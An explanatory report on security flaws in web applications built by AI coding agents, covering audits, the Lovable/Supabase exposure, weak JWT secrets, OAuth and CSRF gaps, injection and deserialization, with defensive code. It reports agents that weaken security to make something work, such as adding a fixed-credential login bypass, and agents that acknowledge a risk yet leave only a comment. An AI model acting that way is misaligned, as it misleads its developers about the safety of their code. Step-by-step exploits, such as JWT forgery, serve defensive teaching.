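Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers five times as many live applications, all of which use the hosted database service Supabase. The company, a security vendor, found at least one problem in 98% of them and an average of 5.9 per affected site. These numbers are very similar to the audit's, but the problems were much milder. More than half of the findings were low severity or purely informational, and only 18% were critical or high, compared with 66% in the audit. The share of sites with a critical flaw, 16%, is therefore more useful than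 the 98% figure.

An application can also expose data without any flaw in its code. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made an application public unless its creator changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of the results. Red Access found them while investigating employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. Audits of open-source repositories are unlikely to include such applications because companies rarely publish the code of their internal tools.

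### Tracing public vulnerabilities to AI

Public repositories and vulnerability records cover far more software than any of these audits, but they seldom show whether a person or an AI system wrote the faulty code. Researchers have to infer this from the code's style or from signatures in the project's history.

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified AI-written code by its style. They built a detector by combining five existing models that recognize AI-generated text. They ran it on changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. In a test on equal numbers of human-written and AI-written files, the detector recognized 72% of the AI-written ones. Its precision was also about 72%, so it wrongly flagged about 29%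 of the human-written files.

That error rate is too high for this purpose. If AI wrote a tenth of a project's files, the detector would flag a third of all the files, and people would have written almost four-fifths of those flagged. The study's results suggest that something like this happened. It attributes 25% of Java files and 27% of C files to AI, but false alarms alone could produce figures that high. It also puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

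Wang and colleagues also misname the two types of weakness for which they attribute the largest shares to AI, CWE-1236 (50.7%) and CWE-916 (43.1%). They describe CWE-1236 as incorrectly escaped output in general, but MITRE's official entry for *CWE-1236* covers only spreadsheet formulas in exported CSV files. For example, a customer might enter a formula as a company name, and the formula could run when an accountant opens the exported file in Excel. The study describes CWE-916 as the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, which is the official name of CWE-327. MITRE's *CWE-916* covers storing passwords with a hash that is too fast to compute, so that an attacker who steals the hashes can quickly guess the passwords. Both weaknesses are narrow, so they give little support to the study's broader suggestion that AI tools systematically mishandle escaping and cryptography.

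The study also has results on vulnerability repair that are hard to reconcile. In one section, AI introduces a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes in every programming language, but in another, its share of fixes is higher than its share of new vulnerabilities throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI-introduced flaws come mainly from unsafe coding patterns, and that access control and permissions account for only 9.6%. The audit of live applications is better evidence here, because the auditors tested the flaws on running sites and knew that agents had written the code. CVE records also leave out most live web applications, since they mainly cover software that other people install or build on. A company that fixes a missing ownership check in its own billing service usually has no reason to publish an entry.

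The choice of scanner can also skew a ranking toward injection flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep on agents' pull requests and often found SQL injection, command injection and path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the permitted directory. But Semgrep missed every known access-control flaw in the experiment by Duarte and colleagues, so a ranking based on its findings will tend to put injection ahead of access control regardless of which is more common in the agents' code.

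Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, identifies AI involvement by signatures rather than code style. According to its method page, it works backwards from each published vulnerability to the commit that fixed it, then uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find where the faulty code came from. It searches that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. If it finds one, a language model reads both commits and judges whether the earlier one caused the vulnerability, since an agent may have changed the same file for an unrelated reason. Similarly, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for agents' involvement in fixing published vulnerabilities, does not treat a project's use of an agent as proof that the agent wrote the fix.

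By March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 CVEs to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The ratio of these numbers, about 0.2%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI, because only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace and many AI tools leave no signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, described an earlier count as a lower bound. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. It appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 cases because most of the traces are gone.

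New cases rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. This rise could be due to more people using agents or searching for vulnerabilities, without any change in code quality.

Claude Code appeared most often among the 74 cases confirmed at the time, as Infosecurity Magazine also reported, but this doesn't show that it writes less secure code than its competitors. Claude Code usually signs its commit messages. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found in a census of 180 million repositories that GitHub Copilot is the most widely adopted agent but leaves almost no trace in commit histories. A tracker that relies on signatures will therefore catch many more of Claude Code's mistakes than Copilot's.

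The Radar's method is also less likely to attribute a flaw to an agent when the agent left out a check than when it wrote faulty code. To repair an unsafe query, a developer changes the line that contains it, and `git blame` shows which commit that line came from. A developer who repairs a missing ownership check may only add new lines, which leaves no faulty line to trace. The tracker does find some access-control flaws, including one in OpenClaw that let an attacker get past a list of approved users by changing a display name to match an approved ID. The faulty comparison behind that flaw was already in the code.

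## Why do agents get authentication and authorization wrong?

Coding agents usually build a login that works and stores passwords properly, but they often leave out protections that the developer didn't request, such as a limit on password guesses. Authorization is harder, because the right check differs between applications and every route that reaches the data needs it. That difficulty doesn't explain all of the failures, because agents have also left out checks that almost any application would need.

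### Which login protections do agents add on their own?

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, had AI coding assistants write a small Python application with a registration page, a login page and a private dashboard. They used Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex, and GitHub Copilot with each of two Claude models, for a total of five configurations. They then read the code and attacked the running programs.

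Each configuration received four prompts. The first, basic prompt asked for a "production-ready" application and did not mention security. The second added only the word "secure". The third also included a summary of authentication guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. In the fourth, called reprompting, the researchers supplied the guidance again, asked the assistant to list which items its earlier program met, and told it to implement the rest. The table shows how many of the five programs had each protection.

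| Protection | Basic prompt | "Secure" added | NIST guidance | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, salted password hash | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Account lockout after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Automatic logout after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Maximum session length | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| SameSite setting on the cookie | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Protection against forged requests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

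Reprompted programs had the highest overall scores, and Singh and colleagues conclude that "iterative" reprompting is necessary for comprehensive security. However, the prompt in the paper specifies only one audit and one revision. For the protections in the table, most of the improvement came from the NIST guidance. The researchers generated only one program for each combination of configuration and prompt, so a rise from four to five could easily be chance.

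Some of the study's criteria reward visible code more than actual protection. For example, programs lose marks for not generating a salt explicitly, although common password-hashing functions generate one automatically.

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested agents on a larger job. Their company, Amplifying, studies which tools agents choose. They gave Claude Code and Codex six requests in a row, for a login system, file uploads, search, admin controls, webhooks and a production configuration. The requests described the features but deliberately left out most security details. Each agent did the whole series three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, a TypeScript framework, making 12 sessions in total. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 exploit tests on the resulting code.

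On the 25 main tests, Claude Code passed 84.7% and Codex 83.3%. The framework mattered much more than the agent. Both agents passed 92% to 96% with FastAPI but only 73% to 75% with Next.js, which has fewer built-in protections.

### Passwords and repeated guesses

An application should store each password only as a hash, the output of a function that is impractical to reverse. The function should be slow, so that anyone who steals the hashes can test fewer guesses. It should also add a random salt to each password, so that two users with the same password have different hashes.

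Agents mostly hash passwords well. In the study by Singh and colleagues, only Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an ordinary fast hash in response to the basic prompt. In the Amplifying test, every session used a slow hash. Claude Code installed the bcrypt library each time, while Codex used functions built into Python or Node.js.

However, 9 of the 12 Amplifying sessions accepted single-character passwords. A slow hash does little to protect a password like `a`, which an attacker will guess almost immediately.

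A login page also needs throttling, which slows down or blocks repeated attempts. None of the 12 sessions added it, and nothing slowed or blocked 20 failed logins in quick succession. No session added security headers either, which can, for instance, tell the browser not to let another site display the application inside a frame. Ong and Vikati point out that they hadn't asked for throttling and that many companies provide it outside the application, in a gateway or firewall. A site built from this code may therefore still have throttling, even though the agents left it out.

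Sometimes an agent writes a protection but never switches it on. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test of three agents by the security company DryRun. Every code base contained a rate limiter, but no agent had connected it to the application. This may be worse than leaving the rate limiter out, since a reviewer who searches the code for one will find it and may assume it works.

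### Sessions and signing secrets

Anyone who gets a copy of Alice's login cookie or token can act as her until it expires, so a shorter lifetime limits the damage.

None of the five programs generated from the basic prompt logged out inactive users. With the NIST guidance, Cursor ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and Antigravity ended them after 15 minutes of inactivity or 12 hours in total. Antigravity's limits are those for NIST's highest assurance level, which also requires a hardware key and would be excessive for many websites. The right limits depend on the risks a site faces, which differ between a bank and a recipe site.

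All 20 programs cleared the session at logout, but this gives limited protection against cookie theft. Flask, the framework they used, normally keeps the whole session in a signed cookie. Logging out removes the cookie from the user's browser but leaves any stolen copy valid until it expires. Singh and colleagues tested for cookie theft by copying a logged-in user's cookie into another browser, and counted the program as vulnerable if the copy worked. Most websites would fail that test, since a session cookie normally works for whoever presents it.

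Many applications use a JSON Web Token (JWT), a piece of text that contains details such as Alice's user number and role. The server signs the token with a secret so it can detect changes.

This protection fails if an attacker can guess the secret. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes 20,656 applications that the company generated with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Each model also tended to reuse its own set of secrets. GPT-5 used `supersecretjwt` most often.

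Invicti's researcher showed what an attacker could do with it:

1. Log in to the restaurant application as an ordinary customer and copy the token.
2. Change the role in the token from `customer` to `admin`.
3. Sign the altered token with `supersecretjwt`.
4. Put it back in the browser, which opens the admin dashboard.

The 5.7% is the share of applications with the text anywhere in their code, not the share with this vulnerability. Invicti fully reviewed only a few dozen applications by hand. Some of the 1,182 may not use the value to sign anything, and an owner could replace it before putting the application online. But the count leaves out every other predictable secret. The models wrote each application in a single response, without an agent's tools. Invicti also sells a scanner that now looks for these secrets.

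Developers are often advised to keep secrets in environment variables, which are settings supplied from outside the program. Ong and Vikati asked for this in their login request. The restaurant application also kept its secret in an environment variable, but GPT-5 wrote the configuration file that set the variable to `supersecretjwt`. A safer program would generate a random secret during installation, or would not start until someone supplied one.

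Invicti blames the repeated secrets on examples in the models' training data, which is plausible but untested. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), which compares models' code with human answers on Stack Overflow, suggests another cause. Models write complete configurations that run immediately, so they include a value for the secret, while the shorter human answers leave the reader to supply one.

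### Outside logins and forged requests

Suppose the billing application lets customers log in with Google through a standard called OAuth. The application sends Alice's browser to Google, which confirms her identity and sends the browser back with a one-time code. The application then exchanges the code for her details.

The application should also generate a random value called `state`, store it in Alice's session, and check that the same value comes back from Google. Without this check, Bob can start linking his own Google account, stop before the last step, and trick Alice into opening the return link. If Alice is logged in, the application may attach Bob's Google account to her billing account. Bob can then log in as Alice with his own Google password.

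Help Net Security reports that every social login in DryRun's test lacked the `state` parameter and linked accounts insecurely. Account linking is also insecure if an application matches accounts by email address without checking that the login provider has verified the address. Bob could then register Alice's address with a provider that doesn't verify it and gain access to her account.

Human developers make these mistakes too. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found six kinds of critical OAuth misuse among developers working without AI, and five of the six among those with an AI assistant. Both groups left out the `state` parameter and Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which prevents an attacker from using an intercepted login code. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* found that models reliably added PKCE where human answers left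 it out, but wrote the application's OAuth secret into the same file.

The `state` check protects against one form of cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In the general attack, Alice is logged in to the billing application and visits a page that Bob controls. The page makes her browser submit a form that deletes invoice 1042. If the browser attaches her cookie, the request looks like an ordinary one from Alice.

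One defence against cross-site request forgery is to put an unpredictable value in every genuine form and reject requests without it. Another is the cookie's SameSite setting, which tells the browser not to send the cookie with certain requests from other sites. Applications that expect a token in a request header, as Ong and Vikati specified, avoid the classic form of the attack because browsers don't add that header automatically.

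Even after reprompting, two of Singh and colleagues' five programs had no CSRF protection by the study's criteria. The danger was probably smaller than this suggests, because both programs had a SameSite setting that blocks most forged form submissions. The NIST summary in the prompt recommended that setting and did not mention CSRF tokens. The paper also describes its CSRF attack as targeting a change-password page, though none of its prompts asked for one.

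### A valid login can still open someone else's invoice

An application can have all of these login protections and still show Alice another company's invoices. This handler requires a login and uses a parameterized query:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        [invoice_id],
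    ).fetchone()
    return jsonify(dict(invoice))
```

The `@login_required` line turns away anyone who hasn't logged in. After that, the handler never uses the caller's identity, so every customer can read every invoice. To fix the handler, the developer can add the owner to the query:

```python
    invoice = db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND account_id = ?",
        [invoice_id, current_user.account_id],
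    ).fetchone()
    if invoice is None:
        abort(404)
```

The account number has to come from the logged-in session. If the handler reads it from the request instead, Alice can send another company's account number along with the invoice number.

*BACGUARD* (2026), a paper on blocking these attacks while an application runs, gives a similar example in which any logged-in user can open another user's book by entering its title. The attacker's request has the right format and a valid token, so a filter that examines only the request can't tell it from the owner's. The filter would have to check the database to see who owns the book.

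Applications often need to check both what a person's role allows them to do and which records they may do it to. Suppose only administrators may delete invoices, and Carol is an administrator at her own company. A handler that checks only her role will let her delete invoices that belong to Alice's company. The handler must check that Carol is an administrator of the account that owns the invoice.

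The audit of 200 live applications grouped failures of ownership, roles and customer separation as broken access control, so it doesn't show which is most common. Agents did well on roles in the Amplifying test, which included a request for admin controls. Codex passed every test of admin access and Claude Code passed 94.4%.

Some vibe-coded applications run security checks only in the browser, where users can bypass them. Wiz's *Common security risks in vibe-coded apps* describes applications that handled the entire login in the browser, including the password check. The games in DryRun's test accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the player's browser without checking them on the server.

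### Row-level rules and the Lovable case

Some applications have no handler in which to put an ownership check. With Supabase, the hosted database service, the browser can query the database directly. Each visitor's browser receives a public key, which is safe to share if the database has suitable row-level security rules. These rules determine which rows each user may read or change. For the billing application, they could look like this:

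```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_own_invoices ON invoices
FOR SELECT USING (
  account_id IN (
    SELECT account_id FROM members
    WHERE user_id = auth.uid()
  )
);
```

Here `auth.uid()` is the logged-in user's identifier. The policy lets people read only the invoices of accounts they belong to. Changing invoices requires separate policies. Without row-level security on a table that the public key can reach, anyone with the key can read the whole table.

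Applications built with Lovable often relied on this arrangement. On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of the competing platform Replit, examined the network requests of Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. The site's `users` table had no effective row-level rules, and Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes how changing one request returned the entire table, including about 500 email addresses.

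Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to check 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It opened each homepage, recorded the database requests, and changed them to fetch all the data. The script found 303 exposed endpoints in 170 of the projects (about 10%). The exposed information included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, and an attacker could read it without an account.

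The script examined only homepages and never logged in, so it probably missed many exposed tables. It also couldn't distinguish tables that were meant to be public from those that weren't. Some of the endpoints Palmer lists are server functions that return keys, which need their own access checks as well as row-level rules. The 10% figure is therefore a rough measure of missing row-level rules.

An application could have rules and still be unsafe. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, its rules seemed to work for logged-in users, but Palmer bypassed them by removing the header that identified the user, and could then read the data and add records. One new record had its payment status set to "paid", which avoided the site's payment system. A companion note, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), describes the general problem as rules that don't match an application's business logic.

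According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and temporarily took Linkable offline. The company confirmed on March 24 that it had received his report but did not reply further. On April 14, a Palantir engineer independently found the flaw and publicly demonstrated it by extracting home addresses and personal debts.

Ten days later Lovable introduced a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a row-level rule, not whether the rule was correct. A rule containing `USING (true)`, which lets everyone read every row, would pass such a scan. Palmer published the vulnerability on May 29.

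Lovable disputes the vulnerability record. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This is a weak defence for a product aimed at people who can't program, since many of them will never have heard of row-level security. Most of the detailed account comes from a competitor's employee, but the official entry describes the same flaw, including that it lets attackers write to the database.

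A similar failure occurred in January 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder said that AI had written all of the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's Supabase database had no row-level rules, so anyone with the public key could read 1.5 million API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and more than 4,000 private conversations. They could also take over any account and edit any post.

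Moltbook responded quickly and finished the repair in about three hours, but its first two fixes secured only some of the tables. Wiz could still edit posts afterwards, and once Moltbook had blocked that, Wiz found more exposed tables. If the application had denied access by default, its security would not have depended on someone remembering to secure every table.

Symbiotic Security scanned 1,072 Supabase applications and reported that 172 let anyone delete records without logging in, the same number let anyone modify them, and 39 had tables that anyone could read in full. The deletion figure may be too high if the scan did not confirm that records would actually be deleted, because a database can accept a deletion request without an error even when its row-level rules block the deletion.

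### Are the rules simply unwritten?

Agents may fail in these ways because they have no way to know the correct rule. The checks a route needs depend on the application, as the invoice example from *ABSENTIA* showed. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) adds that the access policy comes from an application's designers or its line of business, and that applications follow it implicitly. An agent asked for a PDF download can't tell from the request whether an accountant may see invoices from all of a company's branches.

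A second incident at Lovable shows that people can also struggle with such rules. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that the company originally let other users read the chat history and source code of public projects. It removed this access during 2025, but changes to its back end accidentally restored it in February 2026. Researchers reported the problem, but the outside team that handled such reports closed them because its documentation still described the old policy. The incident shows that a policy change can turn intended behaviour into a vulnerability, but it isn't evidence about agents' code because Lovable doesn't say whether an agent wrote the faulty changes.

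The Amplifying results partly support this explanation. The agents usually enforced admin access, which the developer had requested, but never added throttling, which nobody had mentioned. Ong and Vikati conclude that agents take requests literally and usually build what the developer asks for. But throttling is standard advice for any login page, and an agent can add it without knowing anything about the business.

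*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* has a similar ambiguity. Deng and colleagues traced 658 of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to "hidden security rules", meaning requirements that the user's request did not state. The paper's examples are hashing passwords, validating input and enforcing checks on the server, all of which competent web developers know to do. The category mixes these common practices with rules that only the business could supply, so it doesn't show how often agents lacked the information they needed.

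In other cases the rule was obvious. No plausible business policy would let strangers read Moltbook's private messages and login tokens. One application in Deng and colleagues' audit looked up a user by email address and logged them in without checking the password. The code had a comment to add the check later, but the application went online without it. In another application, the agent responded to a login error by adding a route that bypassed the normal login with a fixed username and password.

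The researchers attributed 50 vulnerabilities to unfinished work that nobody returned to, 174 to designs meant for a demonstration, and 100 to fixes that weakened security to make something work. Together, these make up 27% of the total. The researchers inferred the causes from the code, its comments and its history, so the exact count for each cause is uncertain. But a reminder to add a password check is clear evidence that the agent had the rule that one is needed.

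Deng and colleagues also had agents repeat some of the original programming tasks and reviewed the records of the runs. The agents reintroduced the known vulnerability in 434 runs, and in 90 of those they explicitly acknowledged the risk. They often wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. These runs covered several kinds of vulnerability, so the proportion for access control alone could differ.

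An agent can also fail when the code already contains the rule but the rule is hard to find or apply everywhere. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a paper on detecting access-control flaws, cites earlier research showing that agents struggle when authorization spans several files. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* similarly reports that agents in Tenzai's test handled basic authorization well but did worse as the logic became more complex. In DryRun's test, agents correctly checked the user's identity on ordinary requests. None of the finished games made the same check for WebSockets, the lasting connections that carry live updates, even though the agents had already written the code for it.

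None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same invoice task in three setups. In the first, the repository would contain no ownership rule; in the second, its existing routes would enforce the rule; and in the third, the request would also state it. If agents failed only in the first setup, that would suggest they lacked information. If they failed in the second but succeeded in the third, the difficulty would be finding the rule. Failures in the third would show that stating the rule is not enough.

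## How safely do agents handle queries, page output, deserialization and object mapping?

Coding agents usually write safe database queries and web pages when they use a framework in the ordinary way. They are less reliable when a feature needs something the framework's safe method can't do. Researchers have measured deserialization and object mapping too rarely for anyone to know how often agents get them wrong.

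Handling queries, page output and deserialization safely takes less knowledge of the business than authorization does, because the rules against injection are the same in every application. Object mapping is harder because somebody has to decide which fields a user may change.

### Database queries

Many applications get parameterized queries automatically from an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that builds queries from ordinary program code.

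In their test of login systems, Singh and colleagues required hand-written SQL and ruled out an ORM to see whether the assistants would protect the queries without being told to. All 20 programs used parameterized queries, including the five from the basic prompt. Tenzai's summary of its own test, in the program of AppSec Day Israel (2026), also reports that agents consistently used parameterized queries.

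However, the login programs covered only the easy part of the problem. They mainly had to look up a user and add a new one, and both tasks take only values from the user. A query parameter can hold a value, but not a column name, a table name or an SQL keyword.

Imagine that a developer at the billing company asks an agent to let customers sort their invoices. The agent might first write `ORDER BY ?` and pass the column name as a parameter. The database would treat the name as a fixed piece of text that is the same for every row, so the query would run without sorting anything. The quickest repair is to paste the name into the command:

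```python
sort = request.args["sort"]
invoices = db.execute(
    f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE account_id = ? ORDER BY {sort}",
    [current_user.account_id],
).fetchall()
```

Sorting now works, and the account number is still a proper parameter. But Alice can replace the column name with an expression, such as one that sorts by date if the administrator's password hash starts with "a" and by amount otherwise. She can then see from the order of her own invoices whether the guess was right, and use a script to recover the whole hash one character at a time.

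The safe version looks up the user's choice in a list of permitted columns:

```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"date": "issued_at", "amount": "total"}
sort = SORT_COLUMNS.get(request.args.get("sort"), "issued_at")
```

The text that reaches the command now always comes from the program. The same method works for table names and sort direction.

An agent can also bypass an ORM's protection by writing SQL by hand, which most ORMs allow and developers need for complicated reports. Prisma, a popular ORM for TypeScript, has one function for raw SQL that parameterizes inserted values and another, `$queryRawUnsafe`, that accepts a finished string. Search forms with many optional filters carry a similar risk because they lead programmers to assemble the query from fragments, and a single fragment containing the user's text makes the whole query unsafe.

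The published results don't show how agents handle these harder cases. Veracode reports a single pass rate, 83.7%, for all its SQL injection tasks, and it's unclear from Tenzai's summary whether its three applications needed sortable columns or hand-written fragments. Both tests also examined newly written code, so they don't measure how often later edits make a safe query unsafe.

### Page output

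Modern frameworks protect pages by escaping text automatically. In React, the component `<p>{invoice.memo}</p>` displays the memo as text even if it contains a script. Django templates and Flask's Jinja templates also escape text in HTML pages by default.

Each of these frameworks also has a way to turn escaping off. React has the `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` property, Vue has `v-html`, and Django and Jinja have the `safe` filter. Code can also bypass the framework and write to the page with the browser's `innerHTML` or `document.write`.

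An ordinary feature request can lead an agent to write unsafe page output. If the developer asks for bold text and links in invoice memos, the agent may convert each memo to HTML. React escapes the result, so customers see the literal characters `<strong>`. The agent can fix this by switching to `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which makes the formatting work but also lets any script in a memo run. A safe version first passes the HTML through a sanitizer such as DOMPurify, which removes scripts and keeps harmless formatting.

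Escaping alone doesn't protect every part of a page. A customer might enter a web address that starts with `javascript:` and contains no characters that need escaping. If the application links to that address, some frameworks will let the code in it run when somebody clicks the link. The application therefore has to check that the address starts with `http:` or `https:`.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* describes a live application that converted an outside service's response to JSON text and put it into the page with `document.write`, without escaping it. This conversion normally leaves HTML tags intact, so an attacker who controls part of the response can add a script, even though the conversion can look like a safety measure.

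Results for page output depend heavily on whether a framework does the escaping. Models passed only 18% of Veracode's single-function cross-site scripting tasks. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), which also tested isolated pieces of code, lists cross-site scripting among the weaknesses shared by its models, including GPT-5. In the complete applications Tenzai tested, agents often failed to sanitize input, but they used front-end frameworks properly and none of the resulting flaws was exploitable.

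Storing a memo exactly as the customer typed it is normal practice, since the right escaping depends on where the text will appear. But every new place that displays the memo then has to escape it. If an agent later adds an email or a printable page and builds the HTML by hand, the framework won't escape the memo there.

### Why did the live audit find so many injection flaws?

Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in 15 applications, but injection was the second most common type of flaw in the audit of live applications, with 199 flaws across 54% of the sites. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because if each of Tenzai's applications had a 54% chance of containing such a flaw, the probability of finding none in 15 would be about 1 in 100,000. This calculation treats the applications as independent, although each agent built three of them, but the gap is too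 large for that to matter much.

The two results differ partly because they cover different things. Tenzai's result concerns two kinds of injection. In their audit, Deng and colleagues counted any case in which untrusted input reached a database command, a page or "other sensitive sinks" without proper checks. One example is the command injection flaw in the healthcare provider's platform.

OWASP's injection category is so broad that a study using it could report many injection flaws without finding any SQL injection. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in SusVibes by OWASP category, 12 types fell under injection, including operating-system command injection, code injection and improper input validation. Improper input validation was also the most frequent weakness in the study of isolated code that included GPT-5.

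The category boundaries can also make the agents Tenzai tested look better than they were. According to SecurityWeek, all five introduced server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make the server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. This flaw also involves untrusted input reaching a dangerous operation, but Zhao and colleagues list it under broken access control in their table.

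Definitions probably don't account for the whole difference. The audit doesn't give separate totals for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but 95 of the 199 flaws were in front-end code. Most of these were probably cross-site scripting, since SQL injection normally happens on the server. The auditors rated 69 of the 95 critical or high in severity. So live applications probably contained a substantial number of the kind of page-output flaw that Tenzai didn't find.

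Frameworks offer only a partial explanation, because React was common among the audited applications too. A framework protects an application only when the agent uses its safe functions. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked several models for a function that returns an image by name. Google's Gemini and IBM's watsonx both wrote code for the Flask framework. Gemini's code could return almost any file on the server, while watsonx used a Flask function that blocks access outside the image folder.

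How people built the applications probably matters more. Tenzai gave each agent exact requirements and specified the technologies. People who build an application for themselves often make many requests over several days, and some of those requests will call for custom HTML or unusual queries. Deng and colleagues also traced 110 vulnerabilities of all kinds to protections that an agent added in one part of the code but not in others. This mistake was especially common in access control, injection and authentication.

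Differences between models could also contribute, but the data can't show how much. Tenzai used five agents, while the audit covered applications built with Claude Code or Lovable and doesn't break down its results by model. Some of the models used to build the audited applications may have been older than Tenzai's and others newer.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Agents seldom make textbook mistakes when they build a standard application from a clear specification, but more than half of the live applications had at least one path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. Researchers would need to publish the CWE number of each flaw to show how many are SQL injection.

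### Deserialization

The danger of rebuilding an object from received data depends mainly on what the format can contain.

| Format | What the received data can do | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Python `pickle` | Call functions during loading | JSON |
| Java native serialization | Choose which available classes to create, and trigger code in them | JSON with a fixed structure |
| PHP `unserialize` | Choose which available classes to create, and trigger some of their methods | `json_decode` |
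| Plain JSON | Supply text, numbers, lists and similar values | Check the values before using them |

Python's pickle format is the easiest to attack because, as *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains, a pickle is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the object. Some developers try to make pickle safe by writing a restricted loader, but earlier research cited in the paper found insecure custom loaders in 25% of the projects studied.

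Attackers who tamper with serialized Java or PHP data usually reuse classes already installed with the application rather than sending new code. They arrange these classes so that their normal loading or cleanup code does something harmful. OWASP's *A08:2021* (2021) gives an example in which an application sends a user's state back and forth as a serialized Java object. An attacker notices that the data starts with `rO0`, which identifies a Java object, and uses a ready-made tool to take over the server.

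Plain JSON avoids this danger because it cannot name a class or a function. Some libraries can add class names to JSON, which brings the danger back. The application must also check what the JSON contains, since Alice can still edit an unsigned cookie.

An attacker who guesses a predictable signing secret such as `supersecretkey` can impersonate other users if the signed cookie holds JSON. If it holds a pickle, the attacker can do more damage by running commands on the server.

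An agent might switch from JSON to pickle to get rid of an error. Suppose the billing application stores a customer's report settings in a cookie, including a start date. Python's standard JSON library can't convert a date object and raises an error. Switching to pickle removes the error, and a test that saves and reloads the settings will pass. The safe fix is to store the date as text, such as `2026-12-05`, and convert it back after loading.

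#### How often do agents choose an unsafe format?

There is very little evidence on how often agents write unsafe deserialization code. Morkonda and colleagues gave seven AI models nine Python tasks designed to elicit it and found no examples. The models used safe functions such as `json.loads` and `yaml.safe_load`. This is encouraging, especially since the models date from 2024.

But the models were only writing short pieces of code, not working as agents. The search could also have missed flaws. The static analyzer CodeQL found no deserialization flaws and no instances of five other types of weakness, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for all six and report only those it was confident about. Even if GPT-4o missed nothing, finding no flaws in 63 answers would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%.

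Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, found unsafe deserialization. They had AI systems repair bugs in real Python projects and looked for vulnerabilities that the repairs introduced. They kept only files in which at least two of three scanners reported a new problem, and one researcher then checked each finding. Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, introduced more deserialization flaws than the human developers who repaired the same bugs. Across all kinds of vulnerability, it introduced 135 and the developers introduced 12.

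OpenHands, one of the agents studied, wrote a repair for the testing tool pytest that saved a result to a file in Python's native `marshal` format and then loaded it again. To exploit this code, an attacker would have to alter that file, which is much harder than changing a cookie. The example is therefore weak evidence about the risk to web applications.

Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, name insecure deserialization among the problems that a scanner reported in seven small vibe-coded applications. The paper doesn't give the number of cases or describe any check of the scanner's findings. Its counts for high, medium and low severity also add up to 914, not the 970 issues it reports in total.

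The larger studies of agents contain little evidence on deserialization. SusVibes covers 79 types of weakness but not CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data). In the audit of live applications, such flaws would fall under data integrity, a category with only 12 flaws, none of them critical. The audit therefore probably found few cases, if any, in which a stranger could run commands through deserialization.

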